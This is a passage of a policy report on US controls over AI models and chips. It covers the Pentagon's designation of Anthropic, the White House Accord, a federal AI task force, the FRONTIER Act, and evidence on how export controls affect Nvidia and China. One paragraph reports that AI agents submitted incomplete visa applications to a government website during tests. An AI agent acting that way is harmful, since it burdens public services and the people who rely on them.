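The Pentagon had already tried to limit the use of Anthropic's models, for an almost opposite reason. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Secretary Pete Hegseth announced at the end of February 2026 that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon formally did so in early March.

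The designation restricts defense contractors' use of Anthropic's products in their work for the Pentagon. Congress wrote the underlying laws mainly to keep out suppliers that a foreign enemy might use for sabotage or spying. Anthropic is an American company that was designated because it insisted on terms in a contract. Rozenshtein calls the designation "legally dubious".

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. On March 26 a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked one of the designations, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Anthropic was still fighting the blacklisting in mid-June, when Hegseth cited the export order as proof that he had been right.

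The designation is a crude way to control access. It applies to a whole company rather than to specific dangerous models, so it covers Anthropic's weakest chatbot as well as Mythos 5. It does nothing about foreign users. It is also much easier to challenge in court than an export letter, because the Export Control Reform Act's exemption from judicial review does not cover it. Anthropic got its first ruling within about three weeks.

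The two actions are hard to reconcile. In March one department declared Anthropic too risky for military suppliers, and in June another approved the company's most powerful model for organizations that protect critical infrastructure.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. Trump called the promises "morally binding", but they are voluntary and the Accord sets no penalty for breaking them.

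The government may have slightly more power over the signatories than this suggests, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public. If a developer falsely advertised that an outside auditor had checked its controls, the FTC could bring a case without any new law. It would have a much weaker case against a developer that hired an undemanding auditor.

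Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days later. Jay Clayton leads it along with FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and federal personnel chief Scott Kupor. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the groups they are to consult, including AI companies, critical infrastructure operators and religious organizations.

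The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what role the federal government should play in overseeing it. The deadline is February 1, 2027, counting from the October 4 announcement. The Force must also review how agencies learn of AI-related hacks, jailbreaks and other failures, and whether they could respond better with their existing powers (Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026)). Under its charter, it must deal with threats without regulating so heavily that it stifles innovation. Clayton had already rejected a pause in AI development and said that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with AI's harms (Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

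Clayton soon sounded stricter. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that by October 16 the Force was telling laboratories to report incidents and warning that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". A day later Clayton described the government as "the cop on the beat". MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the Force is considering mandatory reporting. Clayton gave the example of 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's AI agents submitted through the State Department's website during tests between May and August.

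Officials need incident reports to decide when limits on who may use a model are justified. In June the government depended on what Amazon chose to tell it. A reporting rule would have to define an incident, set a deadline for reporting it and specify who may see the report. A rule that covered every jailbreak would occupy CAISI's small staff with trivial ones, while one that covered only jailbreaks that had already caused harm would alert officials to the dangerous ones too late. Anthropic's severity scale could help officials decide which jailbreaks companies must report.

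The Force is a coordinating group and cannot impose such a rule on its own. Trump might use the Defense Production Act, as Biden did in 2023 to get reports from developers, if the necessary powers are in effect. Ferguson's FTC can order companies to answer written questions about their business, but this suits a single study better than permanent reporting. Otherwise, a lasting national requirement would need an act of Congress. California already requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days.

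### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored the FRONTIER Act to regulate developers of the most capable models. Trahan was rewriting it in November. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her new version would require more reporting of safety incidents and make developers disclose and audit "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Federal law would override only weaker state laws, so California could keep stricter rules.

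Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends on January 3, so she would have to reintroduce it. The new Democratic majority could then pass it in the House. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to end debate, so Democrats, with 56 seats, would need at least four Republicans, whose votes will be harder to get without a Republican sponsor. Trump could still veto the bill if it passed both chambers.

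The changes Politico described would make developers tell the government more, but would not in themselves give an official the power to stop a release. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, want Congress to grant the power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that, two days before Lutnick's letter arrived, Amodei proposed mandatory testing by a qualified third party. He also wanted protection against political favoritism, which a private letter from a cabinet secretary does not offer.

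| Route | Speed | Precision | Legal basis | Openness to challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export control letter | Hours | Poor when it depends on users' nationality | Doubtful for use of a model, strong for weights | Narrow, and a case may outlast the order |
| CAISI testing | Up to 30 days before release | High, but cannot stop a release | Developer's consent | Little to challenge |
| Staged release | Immediate, if the developer agrees | High, because it names each user | Consent, under the threat of a letter | None for customers left out |
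| Supply-chain designation | About a week from announcement to notice | Poor, because it covers a whole company | Disputed | Ordinary lawsuits; one blocked part of it in three weeks |
| White House Accord | Immediate | Low | None beyond the FTC's power over deception | Little to challenge |
| Statute such as the FRONTIER Act | Months at best | Depends on the text | Strongest | Mainly constitutional claims |

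BIS has an option between a private letter and a statute. Mayer Brown suggests that it could publish a control under ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet on its control list. BIS would have to describe the abilities that make a model dangerous, and the control would then apply to OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic. The listing would last a year unless BIS renewed it. It would require the agreement of the Defense and State departments, so it would take longer to issue than a private letter. BIS would also need a better answer to whether using a model is an export. But developers would know the rule before they released a model, and BIS could limit it to particular countries. A developer can block a country far more easily than it can check every user's citizenship.

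## Measured effects on American firms and on China

In the four years after the first broad chip controls, Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew almost twentyfold, and Chinese developers kept releasing models that were only months behind the best American ones. Demand for AI boomed over the same period, so neither fact measures the effect of the controls. A better test is to compare companies that lost customers because of the controls with similar companies that did not.

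### American suppliers of blacklisted companies

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, uses a commercial database to find the American suppliers of 732 Chinese organizations on three BIS lists, including the Entity List. For most outcomes, it compares each supplier with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no customers on the lists. For share prices, it compares each supplier's return with the return predicted from movements in the wider market.

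| Outcome | Companies and years | Effect of a customer's listing |
|---|---|---|
| Share price | 156 suppliers, 2010–2022 | 2.5 percent lower after 20 days |
| Revenue | 655 companies, including 126 suppliers, 2007–2022 | 8.6 percent lower |
| Operating profit | Same | Lower by a quarter of the suppliers' average |
| Employees | Same | 6.6 percent fewer |
| Capital spending | Same | No significant change |
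| Bank lending | 331 companies, including 71 suppliers, 2012–2023 | Smaller term loans, higher interest margins, shorter terms |

The fall in share prices reduced the average supplier's market value by $857 million, or about $130 billion for all 156 suppliers. Suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, perhaps because they feared that those customers would resell to listed ones or end up on a list themselves. Over the next three years, the suppliers did not replace the Chinese customers they had lost with new ones in the United States or allied countries.

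The most quoted result, the $130 billion, is easy to misread because it measures a fall in the companies' market value, which reflects investors' forecasts of future profits. The revenue and employment figures are better evidence of actual harm, but they may somewhat overstate it. When BIS had listed a Chinese customer several times, the researchers counted the supplier only if the first listing caused the largest fall in its share price. This removed 17 of the 156 cases, probably ones with small effects. The researchers report similar but less precise results with those cases included.

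The study's main weakness as a guide to AI chips is that nearly all its data come from before October 2022. The typical control in that period barred sales to a named customer such as Huawei, and a maker of telecom parts that lost Huawei in 2019 had trouble finding another buyer. Nvidia can replace lost customers more easily, because demand for its chips in 2026 exceeds supply.

*Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, a related study by Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, found that mutual funds holding the suppliers' shares had lower and more volatile returns, so some of the cost reached ordinary savers.

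Fukao, Hayakawa and colleagues studied products instead of customers. They matched the goods under American export controls with detailed trade statistics for 2017 to 2021, and compared the change in American exports to China with the change in exports to other countries. They did not find the effect they expected. Both results can be right, because trade statistics do not identify the buyer. If an American company stops selling a part to Huawei and an American competitor sells more of it to another Chinese firm, the first company loses sales but total exports may not change.

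### Nvidia's lost sales

Nvidia's clearest loss was a $4.5 billion charge on H20 chips it had already made or ordered. The government restricted the H20 in April 2025, and Nvidia had few other places to sell it.

The sales Nvidia lost are harder to count. Its revenue from China rose from $7.1 billion in the year to January 2022 to $17.1 billion in the year to January 2025, but fell from 26 percent to 13 percent of its total revenue. By the autumn of 2025 its data center chip sales to China were "essentially nil", according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025). Eastland reports that Nvidia made $2.4 billion in China from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026.

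That is about 2 percent of the $115.8 billion in total revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter, up 103 percent from a year earlier. The company forecast $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming no data center computing revenue from China (Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27*).

Jensen Huang has said that American policy forced Nvidia to give up a Chinese market worth $50 billion. If that is an annual figure and Nvidia could have won the entire market, its revenue would have been $12.5 billion a quarter higher, or about 11 percent of its current quarterly revenue. By comparison, Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew by almost $59 billion in a single year. The $12.5 billion figure overstates what the controls cost Nvidia, because the company used much of the same scarce supply of wafers and memory to make chips for other customers, and because Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 and H200. The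 loss would be larger if chip supply exceeded demand.

Revenue figures by country are also imprecise. Fortune (2025) reports that in mid-2025 Nvidia's sales to customers with a billing address in China fell to $2.8 billion, from $3.7 billion a year earlier, while sales billed to Singapore rose 80 percent to $10.1 billion. Nvidia says the products billed to Singapore almost always go somewhere else.

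### Research spending and equipment makers

The main economic argument against the controls is that sales to China pay for American research. In 2020 the Boston Consulting Group forecast that a complete ban on selling chips to China would cost American chip companies 37 percent of their revenue and force them to cut research heavily. The government never imposed a complete ban, so the forecast is untested.

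Nvidia's spending gives little support to the argument that export controls reduce its research. Its research budget rose from $5.3 billion in fiscal 2022 to $12.9 billion in fiscal 2025. In the three months to October 2026, it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share purchases. A company with that much spare cash can pay for any research project it thinks worthwhile. The argument is more plausible for smaller suppliers. Crosignani and colleagues found that a listing reduced suppliers' cash flow by about a fifth of its average. A company in that position may well cut research, but they measured capital spending rather than research.

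Equipment makers' forecasts have been a poor guide to their later sales. Lam Research predicted in October 2022 that the new controls would cost it $2 billion to $2.5 billion in 2023. But in the year to June 2024, Lam earned 42 percent of its revenue in China, up from 31 percent two years earlier, as Chinese factories bought machines for older kinds of chips. Lam may have been right about the sales it lost, but other Chinese orders more than replaced them. In October 2025 Applied Materials expected the affiliates rule to cost it $600 million over the next fiscal year, about 2 percent of its revenue, but the trade truce suspended the rule after six weeks.

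### How many AI chips China makes

A former congressman writing in Townhall cites Huawei's shipments of 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026 as a sign that US chip controls have helped Chinese chipmakers. The figure comes from a report by the market research firm IDC, which Reuters saw (Baptista and Pan, in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*).

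IDC counted about 2 million AI chips shipped in China in those six months. Nvidia supplied 678,000 of them, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, which gave it a 34 percent share. Huawei had 28 percent, and four other Chinese companies together had 19 percent. IDC put Nvidia's share for all of 2025 at 55 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*.

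These figures show that Chinese suppliers are replacing Nvidia, but they do not show that China is getting many more chips. IDC's growth rates imply that the total rose by only about 5 percent from the first half of 2025.

IDC's count of Nvidia chips is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $10,000 each, 678,000 chips would have cost $6.8 billion, yet Nvidia has been telling investors to expect almost no revenue from Chinese data centers. IDC did not say which products it counted or whether it included smuggled ones. Other estimates are much lower. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* put Nvidia's Chinese market share at zero in its headline and cited Bernstein analysts who thought it could fall to about 8 percent in the coming years.

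### How good the chips are

Epoch AI estimates the total computing power of the AI chips that Huawei and Nvidia produce, which a count of chips doesn't show because some chips are more powerful than others. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6 percent at the top of Epoch's range.

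Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, half as many as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Tom's Hardware ranks one version of the Ascend 950 between the H100 and the H200, probably because it can do 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 does not support, at twice its 8-bit speed. TPP adjusts for bit length, so the Ascend 950 scores about 8,000 in either case.

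Huawei's worst shortage is of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch estimated its 2026 output by working out where the memory for each chip would come from.

| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung stockpile from 2024 and high-bandwidth memory smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
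| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Only 16 percent of these chips would use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch expects Huawei to use up its stockpile in 2026. The memory controls are therefore taking about two years to have their full effect. Epoch forecasts that Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

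The 2026 estimate comes from a model that relies partly on other analysts' guesses about Chinese memory factories, so the exact mix of chips is uncertain. To reach 1.5 million, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 chips in the second half of the year. But the conclusion does not depend on that number. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for strict controls, assumed that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026 and still put its output at 4 percent of Nvidia's. These figures cover only Huawei, which by IDC's count ships about three-fifths of the chips that the five largest Chinese suppliers sell in China.

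Epoch's forecasts for later years are less certain. If Huawei relies on domestic suppliers, Epoch expects Nvidia's lead in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. Nvidia's chips would meanwhile improve faster than Huawei's, mainly because TSMC can use better lithography machines than SMIC. The equipment controls would then matter more than the memory controls.

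### Shares of the world's computing power

Since 2022 the United States has received 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power and China about 10 percent, including chips it makes itself, according to Epoch AI's analysis of customs records. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies did, and that their share has been falling.

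The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips. If these make up about a third of China's computing power, as Epoch's smuggling estimate implies, including them would raise the figure from 5 percent to 7 or 8 percent. Neither figure includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which may be numerous. Chinese companies also have reasons to hide what they own. When the Federal Reserve (2026) compared the two countries' AI computing clusters, it treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they covered only verified systems.

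China has to expand its AI computing power very fast just to keep its share, because the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (Epoch AI). Huawei's large data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American data center.

### What Chinese developers say

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In a December 2025 paper on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek wrote that the model had less world knowledge than the best closed models because the company had used less computation to train it.

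According to a leaked transcript, Liang told investors that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series (Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*). If he meant B200s, that is about 144 million TPP, or 12 times what the November rule lets a foreign data center rent to Chinese companies without affecting its chip supply. This is still a small fraction of the computing power the largest American laboratories use.

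Huawei's software makes its chips harder to use. Epoch reports that when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek later used Ascend chips for some of V4's training, though Huawei has not said whether this included the long first stage or only the later work, which takes less computing power.

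These statements are useful but not neutral. A founder raising money has a reason to blame his hardware for his model's weaknesses, and a company that depends on Beijing's goodwill has a reason not to criticize Chinese chips in public.

Chinese AI companies are short of capital as well as chips. The analyst Kyle Chan told the House committee on competition with China in April 2026 that they have far less capital than their American competitors. Epoch puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. Even without export controls, these companies would have bought fewer chips than OpenAI.

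### The gap between models

In January 2026 Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It combined scores from many tests into one index and measured how long a Chinese model took to match each American record. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put the gap between open-weight and closed models at four to eight months. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the two estimates partly measure the same thing. Both predate Anthropic's release of Fable 5 in June 2026 and may be out of date.

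Test scores can understate the gap between American and Chinese models if developers train for the tests, or overstate it if Chinese companies are slower to release their models.

The seven-month gap might have been two months, or zero, if DeepSeek and Alibaba had been able to buy as many H100s as they wanted. Opponents of the controls argue that so short a gap shows the controls failed. But DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that Nvidia sold legally through a loophole in the 2022 rule, and other developers used smuggled or rented chips or copied American models' answers. Their success is better evidence of weaknesses in the controls than of what would happen if the controls worked as intended.

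China trails the United States by more time in computing power than in models. The United States has received about seven times as much computing power as China since 2022. If China's total grew 2.5 times a year, it would take a little over two years to reach the present American total. Because the lag in models is shorter, Chinese developers have made up for much of the shortage. Chan points to models that activate only a small part of their network for each word, and to DeepSeek's method of handling long texts with less computation. American companies also use many of their chips to serve customers, which does not improve their next model.

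A seven-month gap between American and Chinese models also doesn't measure how many copies each country can run. If in May China matched an American model released the previous October, American companies could still run far more copies of that model for programmers, researchers or hackers.

China's chip shortage has several causes, including Beijing's limits on Nvidia purchases, Chinese companies' smaller budgets and a worldwide lack of memory, so supporters of the controls are wrong to treat it as proof of success. The best evidence that the controls contributed is that SMIC cannot buy EUV machines and that Huawei has been using up foreign memory it can no longer legally replace.

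BIS wanted the policy to slow China's military, not to cause a shortage, and the military can get priority over Tencent for whatever chips the country has. No public study measures how much the controls have delayed Chinese weapons or intelligence work.

The controls may also have encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own technology. Crosignani and colleagues found that listed Chinese firms formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers and kept about the same total number of suppliers, while those firms' suppliers outside the United States earned more revenue. But the database doesn't measure the quality of substitutes, so a Chinese company that replaces an Nvidia chip with a slower one is still counted as having a supplier.

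The next year or two should provide a better test of the controls. By then, Huawei's stock of foreign memory will probably have run out, and the November rule should have reduced overseas rentals. If Chinese models are still seven months behind, it will be harder to argue that the controls are slowing them much.

### The satellite precedent

The 1998 law took business from American satellite makers, and opponents of the chip bills often warn that the bills could do the same to Nvidia. By the industry's count, the American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from more than 60 percent in the late 1990s to about 40 percent over the following years. In a 2007 Commerce Department survey, space companies attributed roughly $600 million a year in lost foreign sales to the arms-export rules.

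Those figures do not show how much of the fall in market share the law caused. The companies wanted the rule changed, so they had a reason to blame it, and the survey had no comparison group. The telecom crash cut satellite orders soon after the law took effect, and European manufacturers were becoming more competitive anyway. Buyers ordered only a few dozen large commercial satellites a year, so a handful of contracts could also change the shares considerably.

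European companies designed satellites to avoid the rule. Thales Alenia built China a satellite that it advertised as free of controlled American parts, and a Chinese rocket launched it in 2007. But in 2013 the company said that American suppliers had misclassified some components, so its "ITAR-free" satellites had contained controlled parts.

AI chips differ from satellites in two ways. First, a European buyer who disliked the American rules in 2005 could go to Alcatel, whose satellite business later became part of Thales Alenia, or to Astrium, both of which had capable factories in friendly countries. A buyer who dislikes the chip rules today would have to go mainly to Huawei, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank that supports the controls, points out that Huawei cannot produce AI chips at scale because of the limits on chipmaking equipment. The think tank also expects China to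 reserve part of its market for domestic chips whatever the United States allows. Second, American satellite factories often could not replace a lost order, while Nvidia can sell chips denied to one buyer to another for as long as the shortage lasts.

The comparison works better for chipmaking equipment, because ASML and Tokyo Electron already make competing machines outside the United States and could replace their American parts.

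The satellite law also required arms-export licenses for sales to allies such as France and Japan, and most of the sales that American companies lost but could have kept were to allies. When the government moved most commercial satellites back to the milder rules in 2014, it kept the ban on exports to China. The precedent is therefore a better argument against worldwide licensing, like that in the AI Diffusion Rule, than against refusing to sell Blackwell chips to Tencent.

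## The order and pace of a rapid ramp-up

Governments can usually impose a control faster than they can correct it. Congress tightened the satellite rules in one 1998 defense bill and took more than fourteen years to loosen them. A government that wanted to tighten everything at once would have to decide which measures to rush and which to discuss first, and it would still have to wait years for chip factories to be built.

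### A schedule for a sudden decision

The schedule below is a hypothetical one made for this report. It assumes that the president decides on Monday, December 7, 2026, to tighten every control, and that he signs a defense bill containing the three chip bills on December 18. The later dates are estimates based on how long similar measures have taken.

| Deadline | What could be in force | What sets the pace |
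|---|---|---|
| One week (December 14, 2026) | Letters stopping named exports, revocation of H200 licenses, a few Entity List additions | Knowing whom to name |
| 90 days (March 7, 2027) | A rule capping what one Chinese company may rent from all overseas data centers combined | Licensing staff |
| One year (December 7, 2027) | Dutch and Japanese limits on servicing chipmaking tools, location checks on newly exported chips | Allied consent |
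| Five years (December 7, 2031) | New American fabs and packaging plants, data centers at RAND's highest security level | Construction |

In the first week, BIS can send letters to chip and equipment makers restricting sales to particular customers, which requires little more than the customers' names. Its regulations also let it revoke export licenses without notice. Revoking the H200 licenses would change little at first, because Nvidia has already stopped those sales. Letters work better against known customers than against smugglers, because BIS can't name front companies it doesn't know about.

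BIS could end the suspension of the affiliates rule in the same week, but that would be unwise because China would probably restrict rare earths again. Its restrictions in 2025 closed a Ford plant within two months. A large magnet factory that the Pentagon agreed to support in July 2025 is not due to open until 2028. The government would do better to stockpile magnets first. The truce runs out on January 10, so the government would probably have to extend it to have time to build the stockpile.

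Finding staff to review license applications is a bigger obstacle to a 90-day rule than drafting it. BIS issued the H200 rule about five weeks after Trump announced the policy. But federal agencies have recently taken about 100 days on average to hire an employee, so a reviewer whose job BIS advertised on December 7 would typically start in mid-March and would still need training. The February 17 deadline for data centers with existing Chinese contracts falls on day 72, about a month earlier.

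BIS could borrow reviewers from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, but those departments need them for many of the same applications. BIS could also write rules that require fewer decisions, such as flat bans, which take much less staff time than case-by-case review. A hurried, understaffed agency will therefore be tempted to ban too much.

In the first year, the hardest thing to secure is allied consent. The Dutch could have new rules in force by early November 2027 if they again took almost 11 months, but only if they cooperated as they did in 2023, and they are now lobbying against the MATCH Act. Location checks depend less on foreign governments. The Chip Security Act, as introduced, would give Commerce 180 days, until mid-June 2027, to write the requirement.

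Chip factories take the longest. TSMC took about four and a half years to go from announcing its first Arizona factory to volume production, so a similar factory announced in December 2026 would reach it in mid-2031. The most secure data centers could be ready sooner, since the proposed SL5 standard targets 2028 or 2029.

A company that first considered a fab in December 2026 would also miss the 35 percent tax credit, which requires construction to begin by December 31. The Cato Institute's *CHIPS Act Tax Credit* reports that the Senate Finance Committee's chairman and its senior Democrat support an extension. Cato opposes an extension. It estimates that a permanent credit could cost $125 billion to $325 billion over ten years and argues that companies would have made most of the investments anyway.

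The government should therefore start the slowest projects on the first day. If it waits six months to extend the tax credit or negotiate with the Dutch, it cannot make up the time later by sending letters faster. It should also avoid announcing limits in advance on goods that buyers can stockpile before the limits take effect. More licensing staff would keep applications moving, but they would not speed up Dutch consent or the construction of an Arizona fab.

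### When to skip consultation

A simple test can help decide whether to consult companies before issuing a rule. The government should skip consultation if

H × m > p × C

Not consulting saves the government m months, and each month of delay does harm H. It also raises the chance of a serious drafting error by p. Such an error does harm C, which is roughly the harm it does each month multiplied by the months needed to correct it.

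The table applies the test to a narrow letter that stops one company's shipments to a suspected front and to a worldwide licensing rule. All the numbers are invented except the two correction times. Commerce lifted its order on Claude Fable 5 after 18 days, and the AI Diffusion Rule was formally repealed about 18 months after the Trump administration disavowed it.

| | Narrow letter | Worldwide rule |
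|---|---|---|
| Harm per month of delay | $40 million | $100 million |
| Months saved | 2 | 6 |
| Harm avoided by rushing | $80 million | $600 million |
| Added chance of a serious error | 10 percent | 30 percent |
| Monthly cost of the error | $20 million | $400 million |
| Expected cost if correction takes 18 days (0.6 months) | $1.2 million | $72 million |
| Expected cost if correction takes 18 months | $36 million | $2.16 billion |

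The government should rush the letter in either case. It should rush the worldwide rule only if it can correct mistakes quickly. With these numbers, the cutoff for correcting a mistake is five months, when the expected cost of an error reaches $600 million.

Eighteen months is a harsh estimate for the Diffusion Rule, because the government's announcement that it would not enforce the rule presumably removed most of the harm. Suppose such an announcement immediately cut the monthly cost from $400 million to $40 million. The expected cost over 18 months would then be $216 million, and the worldwide rule would pass the test. Quickly announcing that a mistaken rule won't be enforced can be almost as useful as repealing it, provided companies trust the announcement.

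However, foreign customers who switch suppliers during a shutdown may not come back when it ends. If the worldwide rule permanently drove away $3 billion of business, the expected cost would be 0.3 × ($240 million + $3 billion), or $972 million, even if the government corrected the rule after 18 days. In that case, the government should consult first.

The number of companies that receive an order is a poor guide to which column it belongs in. Commerce sent the Fable order to one company, but it covered foreign users everywhere and led to a worldwide shutdown, so its likely cost was much closer to that of a worldwide rule.

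The test is only as reliable as its estimates, and the people who supply them have reasons to exaggerate. BIS may overstate the harm of waiting, and Nvidia may overstate the harm of a mistake. Consultation can also make delay more harmful, because buyers who learn of a planned rule can stock up before it takes effect.

A government can consult the companies an order affects without holding a six-month comment period. Before sending the Fable order, Commerce could have asked Anthropic whether it could tell foreign users from Americans. Anthropic would have needed only minutes to answer, and the answer would have exposed the order's worst flaw.

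### Lawmakers who want binding controls now

Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren and Republican Senator Jim Banks used the Nvidia scandal in November to call for "decisive action" on the AI OVERWATCH Act, according to The Korea Times. Republican Senator Pete Ricketts made a similar appeal for his MATCH Act, and Democratic Representative Bill Foster made one for the Chip Security Act, which he cosponsors.

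The best argument for putting controls in statute is that the administration keeps changing its mind. It restricted the H20 and lifted the restriction within months, and it traded away the affiliates rule after six weeks. A president cannot easily offer China the repeal of a statute, though he can still decline to enforce it. Delay is also risky. In June, FDD Action (2026) warned that China was closing the gap through smuggling, rented chips, distillation and its own chip production, and urged Congress to "move quickly".

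Lawmakers have not moved especially fast on the Chip Security Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the bill. The vote came ten months after the bill was introduced, which gave the chip industry time to raise objections.

Foster says the industry had fewer doubts in private. He told MIT Technology Review that when he asked Nvidia's representatives about tracking, they said "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account. Foster wants his bill to pass, so his word alone would be weak evidence, but Nvidia's decision two weeks later to require location software from some foreign customers makes his account more believable.

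The cost of tracking may also be modest. A company could comply with the bill through site inspections, sworn statements or a signal that each chip sends when it comes online, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, concluded in September that the signal was the cheapest option. The signal would not work in data centers without internet access, so those would still need inspections.

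Conservatives are divided over the White House's pace. American Compass, Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation called the three bills "urgently needed" in a letter to House leaders. Semafor reported at the time that the White House opposed the bills. By November, the White House was adding its own provisions.

### The chip industry's case for waiting

John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, warned in the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) that "rushing to legislate" unproven features could undermine trust in American chips.

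This objection is strongest for changes to hardware. BIS can replace a bad licensing threshold by publishing a new one, but if Congress requires a circuit that turns out to let hackers in, repealing the law does not remove the circuit from chips already in use. The correction time in the test above could then be the life of the chip. The objection applies less to most location checks, because they can run in software, which a company can update.

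The industry's other argument is about lost sales. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) said the GAIN AI Act would halt legitimate foreign sales indefinitely and deprive companies of money they invest in research and factories. Nvidia's recent profits make this argument unconvincing for Nvidia, but smaller suppliers have less money to spare.

Nvidia has also questioned the need to hurry. Infobae reports that in October the company called the diversion of controlled chips "a drop in the ocean" compared with the computing capacity China already has. But Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips supply about a third of China's AI computing power.

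The industry objects to more than speed. When the Biden administration released the Diffusion Rule, Nvidia's Ned Finkle complained that officials had drafted it "in secret and without proper legislative review", according to Fortune (2025). The three chip bills have had months of public debate and committee votes, and the industry opposes them too. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, asked Congress in September to remove them from the defense bill.

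ITI called an 18-month period in the AI OVERWATCH Act "an eternity". That is a fair criticism of fixed performance thresholds, since Nvidia releases a new generation of chips about once a year. But it is a weaker argument against keeping the newest chips from China, because the law is meant to make China fall further behind.

### Anthropic and Clayton

Anthropic left ITI over that letter. Curi (2026) reports in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* that the company supports all three bills. Anthropic accepts government involvement in controls over its own models but wants firmer procedures than it got in June, including the outside testing that Dario Amodei proposed.

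The two positions are reasonably consistent. The chip bills set public rules that apply to every seller, while the June order was a private letter to one company. Published procedures would also let a developer fix a problem before its product had millions of users. But Anthropic would benefit commercially from both positions, because chip controls slow its Chinese competitors and a small rival would find outside testing harder to afford.

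Jay Clayton, who leads the president's AI task force, wants developers and officials to keep talking to each other. In October he said the aim was to make sure that "the government is informed, but we're also not holding people back", MeriTalk reports. At its first meeting, the task force asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models, according to RedState.

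Clayton's approach lets officials learn of a problem without shutting anything down. It could also improve both sides' estimates in the test for rushing. But it would not stop a dangerous release. If a developer reported a serious flaw and refused to fix it, the government would still have to choose between asking again and sending another letter on doubtful legal authority. A recommendation on February 1 would not by itself change that.

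### Making a fast rule less costly

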